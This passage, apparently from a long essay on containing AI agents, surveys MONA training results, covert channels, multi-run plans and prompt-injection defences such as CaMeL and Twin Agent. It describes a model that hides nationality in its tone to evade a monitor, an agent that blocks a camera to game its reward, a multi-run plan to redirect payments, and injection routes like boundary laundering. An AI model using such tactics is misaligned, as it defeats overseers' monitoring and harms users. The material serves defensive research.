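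The model with ordinary training hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the summary. A Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers made her English, the summary became a warning that her margin was extremely low. Swapping nationalities in this way greatly reduced the model's score, which shows that its decisions depended on them. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and the swap made no difference to its score.

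The monitor may not have taught the model to hide things. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used tone. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality from the start, and that training reinforced its use of tone, the only option left.

The third experiment took place on a simple grid and used no language model. An agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 points for each step. An agent trained over a long horizon learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. In a follow-up on the same grid, MONA training removed the camera-blocking behavior from an agent that already had it.

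### What myopic training costs and where it fails

A MONA model will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one with ordinary training, because it can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. The standard example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Missing such a move would be a pure loss in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. But in a job with a vague or faulty measure of success, a baffling move that scores well may be brilliant or a reward hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

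A developer can compromise between the two methods by counting rewards up to some fixed number of steps ahead. On the grid, longer horizons tended to improve performance but also made camera-blocking more common. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well. Even with large errors, at least one horizon gave good performance without camera-blocking.

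The method depends heavily on where the approval comes from. In the safest version, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. Under a looser rule, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this rule to be right more often. At the other extreme, the overseer plays the task out in the real world and rewards whatever worked, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers tested an option in between, in which a second, frozen copy of the model finished each loan decision and the result was used as the approval. The hidden signals came back because the summariser learned to influence the frozen copy.

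*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid experiment and extends it to approval that a model learns. It treats the choice of approval as an open problem, since the guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes. This seems to me the most serious practical difficulty.

Human overseers are slow and expensive, so developers would want a model to approve actions instead. The natural training data for that model is a record of which actions worked.

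MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the training objective gives a MONA agent no incentive to control later states or rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to win approval now, by misleading the overseer if necessary. A model could also plan ahead without being given an incentive to do so, just as a model trained only to predict the next word still writes coherent paragraphs. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2020 that a myopically trained model might learn to pursue goals within its context, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with a settled character could attempt hacks that its training never rewarded. They do not recommend MONA for present systems, where they would rather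 improve monitoring first.

### Plans that survive in records

The loan experiment also gives a reason for caution about run-time limits. The second step never saw the original application, so the two steps shared only the summary, which was enough to carry information between them. Any document that one run writes and another reads can serve as a memory.

Suppose the company in the invoice example has a coding agent maintain its payment software, with a fresh run for each job. The first run adds a function that updates suppliers' bank details from a file. Nothing uses it yet, so it looks harmless, and the run adds "connect to nightly import" to the task list. The second run makes the connection. The third removes an approval check that now makes a test fail. Anyone who can supply the file can then redirect the company's payments. No run needed to remember the earlier ones, because the plan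 was stored in the code and the task list.

The plan might carry over between runs even without the task list. Every run uses the same model, so if training left that model with a harmful goal, every run starts with that goal. Each run can inspect the code, see how far the work has got and take the next step, so a chain of short runs can behave much like one long-lived agent. Checkpoint/restart erases what a run has learned but keeps the model's original tendencies, which is why Drexler needed a harmless starting state.

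Designers can restrict most records without stopping the work, but some much more easily than others.

| Record | Use to a later run | Possible restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of an earlier run | Little, once the result exists | Keep it for human auditors and hide it from later runs |
| Activity log | Tracing faults | Let runs write to it; show them only the entries a fault requires |
| Task list | Knowing what comes next | Let runs mark items done; only a person can add one |
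| Notes on failed attempts | Avoiding the same mistakes | Fixed fields for the change made and the test that failed |
| Code and documents | They are the work itself | Review every change and reject any outside the assigned job |

Hiding transcripts has few drawbacks. Restricting notes is harder, because long tasks often depend on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a reference page from an organisation that tests AI agents, describes the typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. A run without that history would repeat old mistakes, but giving it a full account would mean letting its predecessor send it a free-text message. Limiting notes to fixed fields is a compromise, although even a short form can pass on a lot of information over thousands of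 runs.

An agent has to see the code it is changing. Reviewers can catch an unexplained function, but they will struggle to spot three reasonable changes that are dangerous only in combination, particularly if a different person reviews each one.

The Delegation Risk Framework makes parts stateless by default, with exceptions for jobs such as forecasting, where a record of past accuracy is useful. It would also hide the clock and the number of previous runs, and require the same input to produce the same output, so that a part could not signal to its successors by varying its wording. Gooen overstates the effect of this last requirement when he writes that deterministic outputs eliminate such hidden messages. A summariser could still reveal that an applicant is English by making the summary gloomy, even if it wrote the same summary every time. Replacing the summary with a few checked numbers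 would do more to prevent this.

### How much fits into one run

A plan doesn't have to survive a restart if it fits into a single run. METR's *time horizon* gives some idea of how much an agent can do in one run. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people took. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

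METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace the horizon more than triples in a year, and the paper noted that the trend might have accelerated. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities that matter for AI research have kept growing quickly and become harder to measure.

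The horizons count hours of human work, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times the speed, a model capable of a task that takes a person 16 hours would need just over three hours, so an overnight limit on a run would leave it ample time for two days of skilled work. A cap on steps has a similar problem. Agents often write in one attempt what a person would write in many, so a better model gets more done within the same cap.

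METR also excludes work that splits into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The horizon therefore measures the kind of connected work a harmful plan would require.

The exact figures are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, a measured horizon of 16 hours could really be anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily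 beyond 30 minutes. So going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was a much bigger advance than going from 3 minutes to 30.

Real work is also messier than a benchmark. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason to doubt forecasts of AI replacing whole jobs. It is less reassuring about containment, because breaking into a computer system has a clear test of success, as METR's tasks do, and succeeding half the time may be enough for an attacker.

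A sensible cap would therefore depend on the harm a run could do. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar rule for MONA, which cannot prevent harm within a step. They say each step should be too small, by a safe margin, to have an unacceptably dangerous effect. The payer in the invoice system might be limited to one payment below a fixed amount per run. An agent that edits the payment software might be limited to one small function per run, with a person checking the change before the next run begins. Such an agent would lose much of its advantage on long debugging jobs, because it would have to relearn in each run what it had learned in the last.

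## The case for narrow channels that contain a failure

A part that knows little and runs briefly can still fail. Security engineers generally assume that some part of a large system will be faulty or fooled by an attacker, and they try to keep that part from compromising the rest. For the invoice system, this means assuming that an attacker already controls the reader and working out what the attacker can do next. Since the reader has no tools, the attacker can only fill in the reader's form.

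Engineers call this approach *privilege separation*. The classic example is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers over a network. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes how Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman split such a program in two. One process handles data from strangers and has hardly any rights over the machine. A separate monitor has the rights and takes requests from the first process through a defined channel. An attacker who takes over the exposed process can only send requests, so the damage they can do depends on which requests the monitor accepts.

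Language models make such a channel harder to guard because instructions and data both reach them as text. Jing and colleagues trace how one failure can spread as a result. An agent follows an injected instruction and repeats it in a message, a second agent copies the message into shared memory, and later runs read the memory and follow the instruction too. How far the instruction spreads depends largely on how the channels are connected, and shared memory makes the damage much harder to undo. Splitting a system into parts creates many more places where one agent's output becomes another's input, so splitting helps only if the designer controls what the agents can pass to each other.

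### Lampson's confinement problem

The standard account of what can pass between programs is computer scientist Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. He thought this deserved separate treatment from the risk that the program does its job badly, because a leak, unlike bad work, usually leaves no evidence that the customer can complain about.

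He listed the escape routes he could think of. Each has a close equivalent in the invoice system.

| Route | Lampson's example | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The program remembers the data until its owner next calls it | The reader keeps notes from one email and uses them on the next |
| Storage | The program writes a file that its owner can open, or signals by locking and unlocking a shared file | The reader saves a file in a folder that the payer can open |
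| Legitimate channel | The program hides data in the amount of its bill | The reader hides a message in the cents of the amount field |
| Covert channel | The program varies the load on the machine, which another program can measure | The reader varies how long it takes to reply |

Lampson's first rule was that a confined program must keep no memory between calls, which checkpoint/restart also enforces. Any untrusted program that it calls must be confined too. For the bill, he proposed *masking*, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into the channel. He admitted that letting customers set their own bills sounds absurd, but pointed out that purchase orders work this way. The customer calculates the price from published terms, and the supplier can accept or refuse.

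The invoice system already uses masking for payments. The payer sends the amount on the company's own order, and only if the reader's figure matches it. An attacker who controls the reader can block a payment by reporting a wrong figure but can't increase the amount.

Covert channels are much harder to close. The operating system could slow every program to a fixed pace or generate pointless disk activity to hide the real pattern, but this might use a lot of computing resources. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. If the customer can accept some leakage, he wrote, limiting how much the channels can carry would take fewer resources.

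### How much a message can carry

Suppose the reader does nothing except sort emails into eight categories, such as "invoice" or "complaint". Each answer carries $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If the reader instead writes a free reply of 500 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is

$$500 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 8{,}300 \text{ bits}$$

Sensible English carries much less, since most sequences of tokens are gibberish, but an attacker needn't write sensible English.

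Suppose an attack requires a message of 10,000 bits, perhaps a small malicious program. Two free-form replies could carry it. Sending it in 3-bit labels would take 3,334 calls, and a receiver that keeps nothing between calls could never assemble it, because it never holds more than 3 bits at once. Narrow channels and forgetting therefore work much better together than separately. The attacker could get around both if the receiver wrote each label to a log that later runs could read.

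This arithmetic limits how much information can pass through a channel, but it doesn't directly limit harm. A one-bit "approve" can release ten million dollars as easily as ten. Schroeder de Witt (2026) makes the same point about leaks in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*. Nothing steers an ordinary program with a flaw toward leaking the most damaging fact in a customer's file. A capable agent can pick that fact out and use its single bit to reveal, for example, whether the customer has a particular diagnosis.

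Schroeder de Witt concludes that limiting a channel's capacity supports a claim about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender doesn't choose strategically what to leak, the sender and receiver lack the common ground to settle on a harmful fact, or the channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains. The last condition is fairly easy to meet when the harm requires many bits, as stealing an entire customer database does, but nearly impossible when the harm depends on a yes or a no. A designer therefore needs to limit what each message can trigger as well as its length, for instance by capping the payment that one approval can release.

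### Short questions for overseers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has applied similar reasoning to judgement. Under *low-bandwidth oversight*, each worker (a person or a model) who helps supervise an AI system sees only a short input. A short input leaves less room for a manipulative argument, so fewer possible inputs could mislead the worker.

A 20-bit question can take about a million forms, so a developer could test a model on all of them and look for bad answers. An 8,300-bit message can take roughly $10^{2,500}$ forms, far too many for testing to cover a meaningful share.

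However, the worker also loses context that good judgement often needs. An accountant who receives only an order number and two amounts can confirm that the amounts agree, but will miss a sudden change in a regular supplier's letterhead and tone that they might have noticed in the whole email. Some skills may not work on fragments at all. A clerk who can recognise a forged signature at a glance probably couldn't do it from a written list of pen strokes. Christiano hopes that many workers can rebuild the lost judgement between them, and factored cognition depends on this being possible.

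### A planner that never reads the email

The best-known way to apply privilege separation to language models comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed two models and an ordinary program, the controller, that passes work between them. The *privileged* model has tools and takes instructions from the user. The *quarantined* model has no tools and reads anything that a stranger might have written. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

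1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the real text to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the summary appears on the user's screen.

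The privileged model handles only the names, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches it. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can do nothing except write a bad summary. Willison allowed the quarantined model's output to reach the privileged model only in one case. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and then pass it on.

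Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on the untrusted text. For example, an agent can't fix a reported bug if the part that edits the code gets no information from the bug report.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, therefore widened Willison's exception. Their quarantined model can return whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the designer has vetted. For a bug report, it might return the file, the line number and the type of bug. For a shopping agent, it scores each customer review from 0 to 10 on relevance and on how strongly the review supports the product.

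Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way, and no injection attack succeeded against any of them. They reason that a number can't contain a command, and they keep lists of numbers short so that an attacker can't use them to spell out text. Single numbers should also be kept short, because a long enough number can encode a page of text. For example, a field for an order number should accept only as many digits as real order numbers have.

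### How CaMeL follows the data

The dual-model pattern has another gap. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model extracts the address. An attacker who has added a line to the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document there. The attack changes the *data flow* (the values that go into the system's actions) without changing the *control flow* (which actions the system takes and in what order).

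Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described this gap in 2025 and proposed a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as the first defence he had seen to claim strong guarantees without adding more AI. The privileged model in CaMeL writes its whole plan as a program before the system reads anything untrusted. For the invoice example, the program might look like this:

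```
email = latest_invoice_email()
form  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the order number and amount", email)
order = look_up_order(form.order_number)
if order.is_open and order.amount == form.amount:
    pay(account=order.supplier_account, amount=order.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. At the second line, it gives the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return values of the specified type. The interpreter also labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so `form` carries the email's label. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the inputs against a policy, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. In Bob's case, the policy might allow an address that the user already trusts and require the user's approval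 for any other.

The fixed program protects the control flow because nothing in the email can add a line to the program. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. An agent that follows the instruction pays the attacker and then the real biller, but a plan with a single payment command can pay only once. A list of approved accounts would also block the payment to the attacker, but it wouldn't stop an injection that paid an approved biller twice.

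The labels protect the data flow, but somebody has to write the policies. In the invoice program, `order` comes from a look-up that used a number from the email, so it inherits the email's label too. A policy that blocked every payment with that label would block every invoice. The company would need a more precise rule, such as accepting an account number only if it comes from the supplier file, and similar rules for every other tool. According to Willison, the CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden as a limitation.

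Labels also miss some leaks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) starts with an assistant that has no labels. An injected email makes its quarantined model quote private notes in a reply that the plan was already going to send. Labels let the system stop this leak. But if the plan sends a 1 when the quarantined model answers yes and a 0 when it answers no, whoever receives the number learns the answer, even though both numbers are harmless constants from the plan. This leaks only one bit, but that bit could be important.

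### What the tests found

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. The tasks cover office work, the messaging service Slack, banking and travel. They plant an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a file, and measure how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compares CaMeL with its own, looser design. In that design, an Explore Agent reads everything but can't act, while a Safe Agent acts but can't read anything untrusted. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a hint in ordinary text, limited to 100 characters in some tests and 200 in others. The Explore Agent can follow the Safe Agent's progress, so a hint only has to supply what is missing for the next action. The predecessor of both designs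 is a pair of agents in which the one that acts receives no messages from the other. The paper also tests this predecessor on software bugs whose reports contained injections.

| Test in Hu and colleagues | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
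| Fixing bugs, with GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two agents, no messages back | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but halved the number of completed tasks. Hu and colleagues had allowed it three retries of a failed plan instead of ten, which explains a little of the loss, since the original researchers reported about 35%. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks automatically, reports similar results for the same model on three of the four workplaces. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed from 63.2% to 28.1% and the share of generated attacks that succeeded from 34.7% to 0.3%.

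CaMeL also takes longer to run because, according to *ToolFence* (2026), it has to write a program, interpret it, rewrite it after errors and call the quarantined model for each piece of untrusted text. Some loss of usefulness is deliberate in designs of this kind. A paper that Willison (2025) discusses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes patterns that constrain agents so that they can't solve arbitrary tasks.

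The Twin Agent results provide some of the most direct evidence for limiting channel capacity. A 100-character hint can carry at most about 660 bits. When Hu and colleagues raised the limit on hint length, the agent fixed more bugs, but more attacks also succeeded. The hints also made the system about twice as expensive to run as an undefended agent.

Hu and colleagues then attacked their own design, assuming that the exposed part had failed. They used a second model to write persuasive malicious hints and planted an instruction in each bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one out, which it did every time. A detector blocked most of these hints and the Safe Agent usually ignored the rest, but in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%) it carried out the attacker's instruction. None of those 11 attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated each one five times, so success seems to have depended partly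 on chance. But an attacker who can file unlimited bug reports can keep trying. Willison considers 99% a failing grade in security because attackers look for the remaining 1%. Restricting the channel to a short text hint makes an attack less likely, while a small enough typed field rules out an injected command altogether.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, since they normally choose each click after looking at the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that a planner can write much of the plan in advance, with branches for the screens that might appear. Large commercial models kept up to 57% of their performance with five attempts at each task.

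### Messages between secure agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but a partitioned system may contain several. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave an orchestrator and two subagents their own CaMeL defences. They asked the orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained an attacker's instruction to send the same data by email.

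The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their original plans, but the orchestrator pasted the summary, including the attacker's line, into its instruction to the messaging subagent. That subagent treats the orchestrator's instructions as trusted requests from its user. Without breaking its own rules, it wrote a new plan that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

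Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because text becomes trusted merely by passing from one agent to another. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the defence fails for some user request in any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one untrusted data source. Claude Code and similar tools also pass free text between an orchestrator and its subagents, so the problem isn't limited to CaMeL.

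The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each pair of agents two channels. One carries instructions, which the receiving agent's planner reads. The other carries values that the planner can move around but can't read, with their labels still attached. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool. The orchestrator can then tell the messaging agent to send "the provided content" to "the recipient", and any text an attacker has put in the content stays where the planner can't read it.

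The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four subagents per workplace and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past individual CaMeL used boundary laundering.

On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, Individual CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than 1 point for those two models. Most failures occurred because the orchestrator planned before it saw the data. For example, a subagent that couldn't find records for the requested dates would return records for nearby dates, and the orchestrator's program would use them as if they were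 the ones requested.

Strong models now resist many of these attacks without an added defence. None of the 949 attacks worked on GPT-5.5, and 1.5% worked on Fable 5. A company might reasonably ask whether containment is still worth losing even 13 points of usefulness. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and well known, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt had some success against every frontier model. The case for containment is strongest where a single successful attack would do serious damage.

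### Parallax and the check before each action

Fokou's Parallax instead puts its main barrier between proposing an action and carrying it out. An agent can read anything and propose any action, but its process can't carry actions out. A separate engine does that after a validator approves the proposal. The validator settles easy cases with fixed rules and checks most others with a list of suspicious patterns and a small classifier. A separate language model judges unclear cases from the proposed action alone, and a person decides when that model can't. Before the engine overwrites or deletes anything, it saves a copy that the user can restore.

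Subagents get less freedom than the main agent. Each receives a task description and returns a result, but can't see the main agent's memory, contact other subagents or create subagents of its own. The validator checks a subagent's proposals as strictly as any others.

Fokou tested the design by assuming that the attacker already controlled the agent, partly because three ordinary models had refused every harmful request in early trials, so the tests would have measured the models rather than the design. Fokou therefore removed the model and sent 280 harmful actions straight to the validator. On its default settings, the validator blocked 277 of them (98.9%) and none of 50 legitimate actions. On its strictest settings, it blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions, including ordinary emails and file edits.

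These figures probably overstate how well the design works. The first tests exposed gaps in the rules, and Fokou filled them and reports the results of retesting, apparently on the same attacks. Fifty legitimate actions is also a small sample, and a system with a true false-alarm rate of about 2% could easily have produced no false alarms. Still, starting from a fully compromised agent is a much better test of containment than counting how often a well-behaved model refuses.

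The three attacks that got through were the deletion of a temporary file, a message to a plausible-looking web address and a command that lists a program's settings, which often include passwords. Each could be routine in one situation and harmful in another, and the model that judged them had no information about the situation. Fokou withheld that information to give attackers less opportunity to manipulate the model, which is another example of the trade-off in low-bandwidth oversight.

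### False values and tired users

None of these designs can check whether a permitted value is true. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude false information from their threat model. A dishonest review can still earn a product 10 out of 10 and lead the shopping agent to buy the wrong thing, though it can't make the agent do anything else. In the invoice system, an attacker who knows the number and amount of an open order can send a fake invoice that passes every check. The money goes to the real supplier's account, so the attacker gains little, but the company may pay for goods that never arrived.

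False values can do more damage when a plan has branches. If the program cancels an order whenever a supplier reports a long delay, an attacker can cancel the order by sending an email that reports one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this *branch steering* and finds that some attacks work even with additional defences. Multi-CaMeL also permits it, because the attacker chooses among steps that the planner wrote. The usual remedy is to compare the value with a source that the attacker can't alter. For example, the checker could require a delivery record from the warehouse before it passes on any payment, as many accounts departments do.

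Where no such source exists, most designs ask a person. Willison warned in 2023 that users who see many requests for approval will learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible, and the CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among its unsolved problems. Willison also recounts that in 2025 even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

Narrow channels can reduce this problem by leaving fewer decisions that need a person. The invoice system needs a person only when a supplier's bank details change, which happens rarely enough that a clerk can phone the supplier each time, using the number already on file.

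## The case that separated work is easier to inspect

Narrow channels also produce messages that people can inspect. When the reader in the invoice system passes its form to the checker, the harness can save a copy for an auditor to compare with the email later. An unpartitioned agent does the same work in one long run and may write down some of its reasoning, but nothing forces it to state the order number, amount and due date before it pays.

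Splitting up AI work could therefore make it easier to inspect, both by turning thinking that would have stayed inside a model into messages people can read and by replacing one large unknown with many small ones people can test.

The reader has one job, so a tester can give it 3,000 old emails and compare each form with the right answer. If it makes no mistakes, its true error rate is probably below about 0.1%, at least for emails like those in the test. An attacker's emails may be nothing like them. Nobody could write a comparable test for "handle our accounts", because that agent may face almost any situation and respond in almost any way. Hyland and colleagues describe splitting up the work as moving assurance from a global property of an opaque model to a local property of parts and interfaces. Each part gets a contract that covers its typed interface, its permissions and the records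 it must leave for an audit.

### Factored cognition

Ought, a non-profit research group, worked out an ambitious version of this idea in 2018. Its researchers worried that developers train AI systems mainly on results. Whether a system is aligned depends on how it reaches its answers, which training on results controls only indirectly. The researchers wanted to supervise the reasoning itself. If a person would endorse every step, a bad outcome has to come from a series of endorsed steps. They called this far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point.

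They began with people in place of models. The method works as follows:

1. A worker receives a question and a short time to deal with it, perhaps 15 minutes.
2. The worker either answers it or writes sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to a different worker, who sees nothing else.
3. Those workers can split their questions again. Every question comes with a budget, which its worker divides among the sub-questions, so the process has to stop.
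4. The answers travel back up, and each worker combines the ones they asked for.

The result is a tree of questions and answers. Since the workers are isolated and stop after a few minutes, none of them can build up knowledge that the tree doesn't record. Every question must also be self-contained, because a worker asked "Has he paid us before?" can't answer without knowing who "he" is.

Some material is too long to fit in a question, so Ought let workers pass *pointers*, which are references to a document or an earlier answer that the next worker can open if necessary. A worker can ask why the hero of a novel crashed the car without copying out the novel. Before splitting a problem, a worker can also ask "What approach should we take to this?" and then send a second question that applies the answer. Ought considered this in some ways the most important use of the method, because otherwise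 the result depends on the first worker finding a good split unaided.

The researchers were less sure about problems that people solve only after weeks of study, such as an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who has worked through the earlier chapters has built intuitions that nobody has written down, and it isn't clear how many workers with 15 minutes each could replace those intuitions.

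Where the method works, the tree makes a mistake much easier to find. If each worker asks three sub-questions and the tree has four levels below the original question, it contains $3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120$ sub-answers. An auditor who knows that the final answer is wrong first checks whether it follows from the three answers directly below it. If it doesn't, the top worker made the mistake. If it does, at least one of the three is wrong, and the auditor moves down to that one and repeats the check. The auditor reads at most 12 of the 120 sub-answers, three at each level. But the auditor must be able to recognise a wrong sub-answer, and the search is this short only if the failure has a single origin.

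The tree is also readable only when the system runs it. Big trees take a lot of resources to run, so the long-term plan was to train a fast model to imitate a whole tree and then build new trees from copies of that model. A model trained only on the top-level questions and answers could reach the same answers by a different route, and the record that justified splitting the question would be lost. Ought expected this training to need more than imitation, including tools for examining the fast model's internals.

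### One question, three ways

Language models can act as Ought's workers. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this makes a model's written reasoning more trustworthy. Models often write a *chain of thought*, a series of steps leading to an answer. The text is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached that answer. It often isn't, because a model can write a plausible justification for an answer it picked for another reason.

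One sample question asks whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. Suppose the user adds that they think the answer is no, which is wrong.

In an ordinary chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. It can see the user's opinion throughout, so it might get a date wrong or emphasise an early version of the band Paramore in ways that support that opinion.

In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model writes sub-questions and answers each in turn. For example, it writes "When did The Shins form?" and answers 1996, then "When did Paramore form?" and answers 2004. This resembles factored cognition, except that everything happens in one context, so the user's opinion is still there when the model fills in the years.

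In *factored decomposition*, the model writes the same two sub-questions, and the harness gives each to a fresh run. The run that finds the year for The Shins receives only that question, with no information about Paramore, the comparison or the user, so it can't tell which year would support the user's opinion. A final run receives the original question and both years, then picks an answer.

### What the experiment found

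The researchers gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model. Some questions required several facts, some covered elementary science, and others covered common misconceptions.

Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly, so two of the tests altered the written reasoning and checked how the answer changed. One cut the reasoning short. A model that gives the same answer after seeing only the first line probably wasn't using the rest. The other inserted a mistake at one step, had the model rewrite everything after it, and checked whether the final answer changed. In a third test, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in the example above. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so any loss of accuracy meant that something it hadn't written down was affecting its answers.

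| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The last two columns are the most useful comparison for partition, because both methods use sub-questions but only factored decomposition isolates them. In the test with inserted mistakes, writing sub-questions was enough to make the answer depend much more on the steps. But the model lost more points to the user's suggestion than it did with an ordinary chain of thought. Isolating the sub-questions cut that loss by about two thirds. The remaining 9.2 points probably come from the runs that write the sub-questions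 and combine the answers, since those runs still include the whole question.

All three methods held up about equally well against a second kind of bias, in which the correct choice in every worked example was "A".

Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than a chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% when it had worked examples and wrote no reasoning. A chain of thought added 6.3 points to that and factored decomposition added only 2.1, so isolation lost two thirds of the benefit of reasoning. Some sub-questions weren't self-contained, and the model sometimes repeated an unanswerable one instead of rewording it. At other times the sub-answers supported more than one choice, and the model picked one without explaining why.

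This is decent evidence that isolation keeps an unstated influence out of the steps. But it is old and fairly narrow, covering one model and short factual questions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought that training a model to answer questions by splitting them might reduce the loss.

Later researchers mostly tried to preserve readable reasoning inside a single model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring the chain of thought as a promising but imperfect method, and warned that developers could easily lose the ability to do so. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) described an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. This training improved monitoring in all three models they tried whose reasoning had become less informative, for instance because earlier training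 had compressed it. It also made the reasoning of ordinary models more relevant to their final answers.

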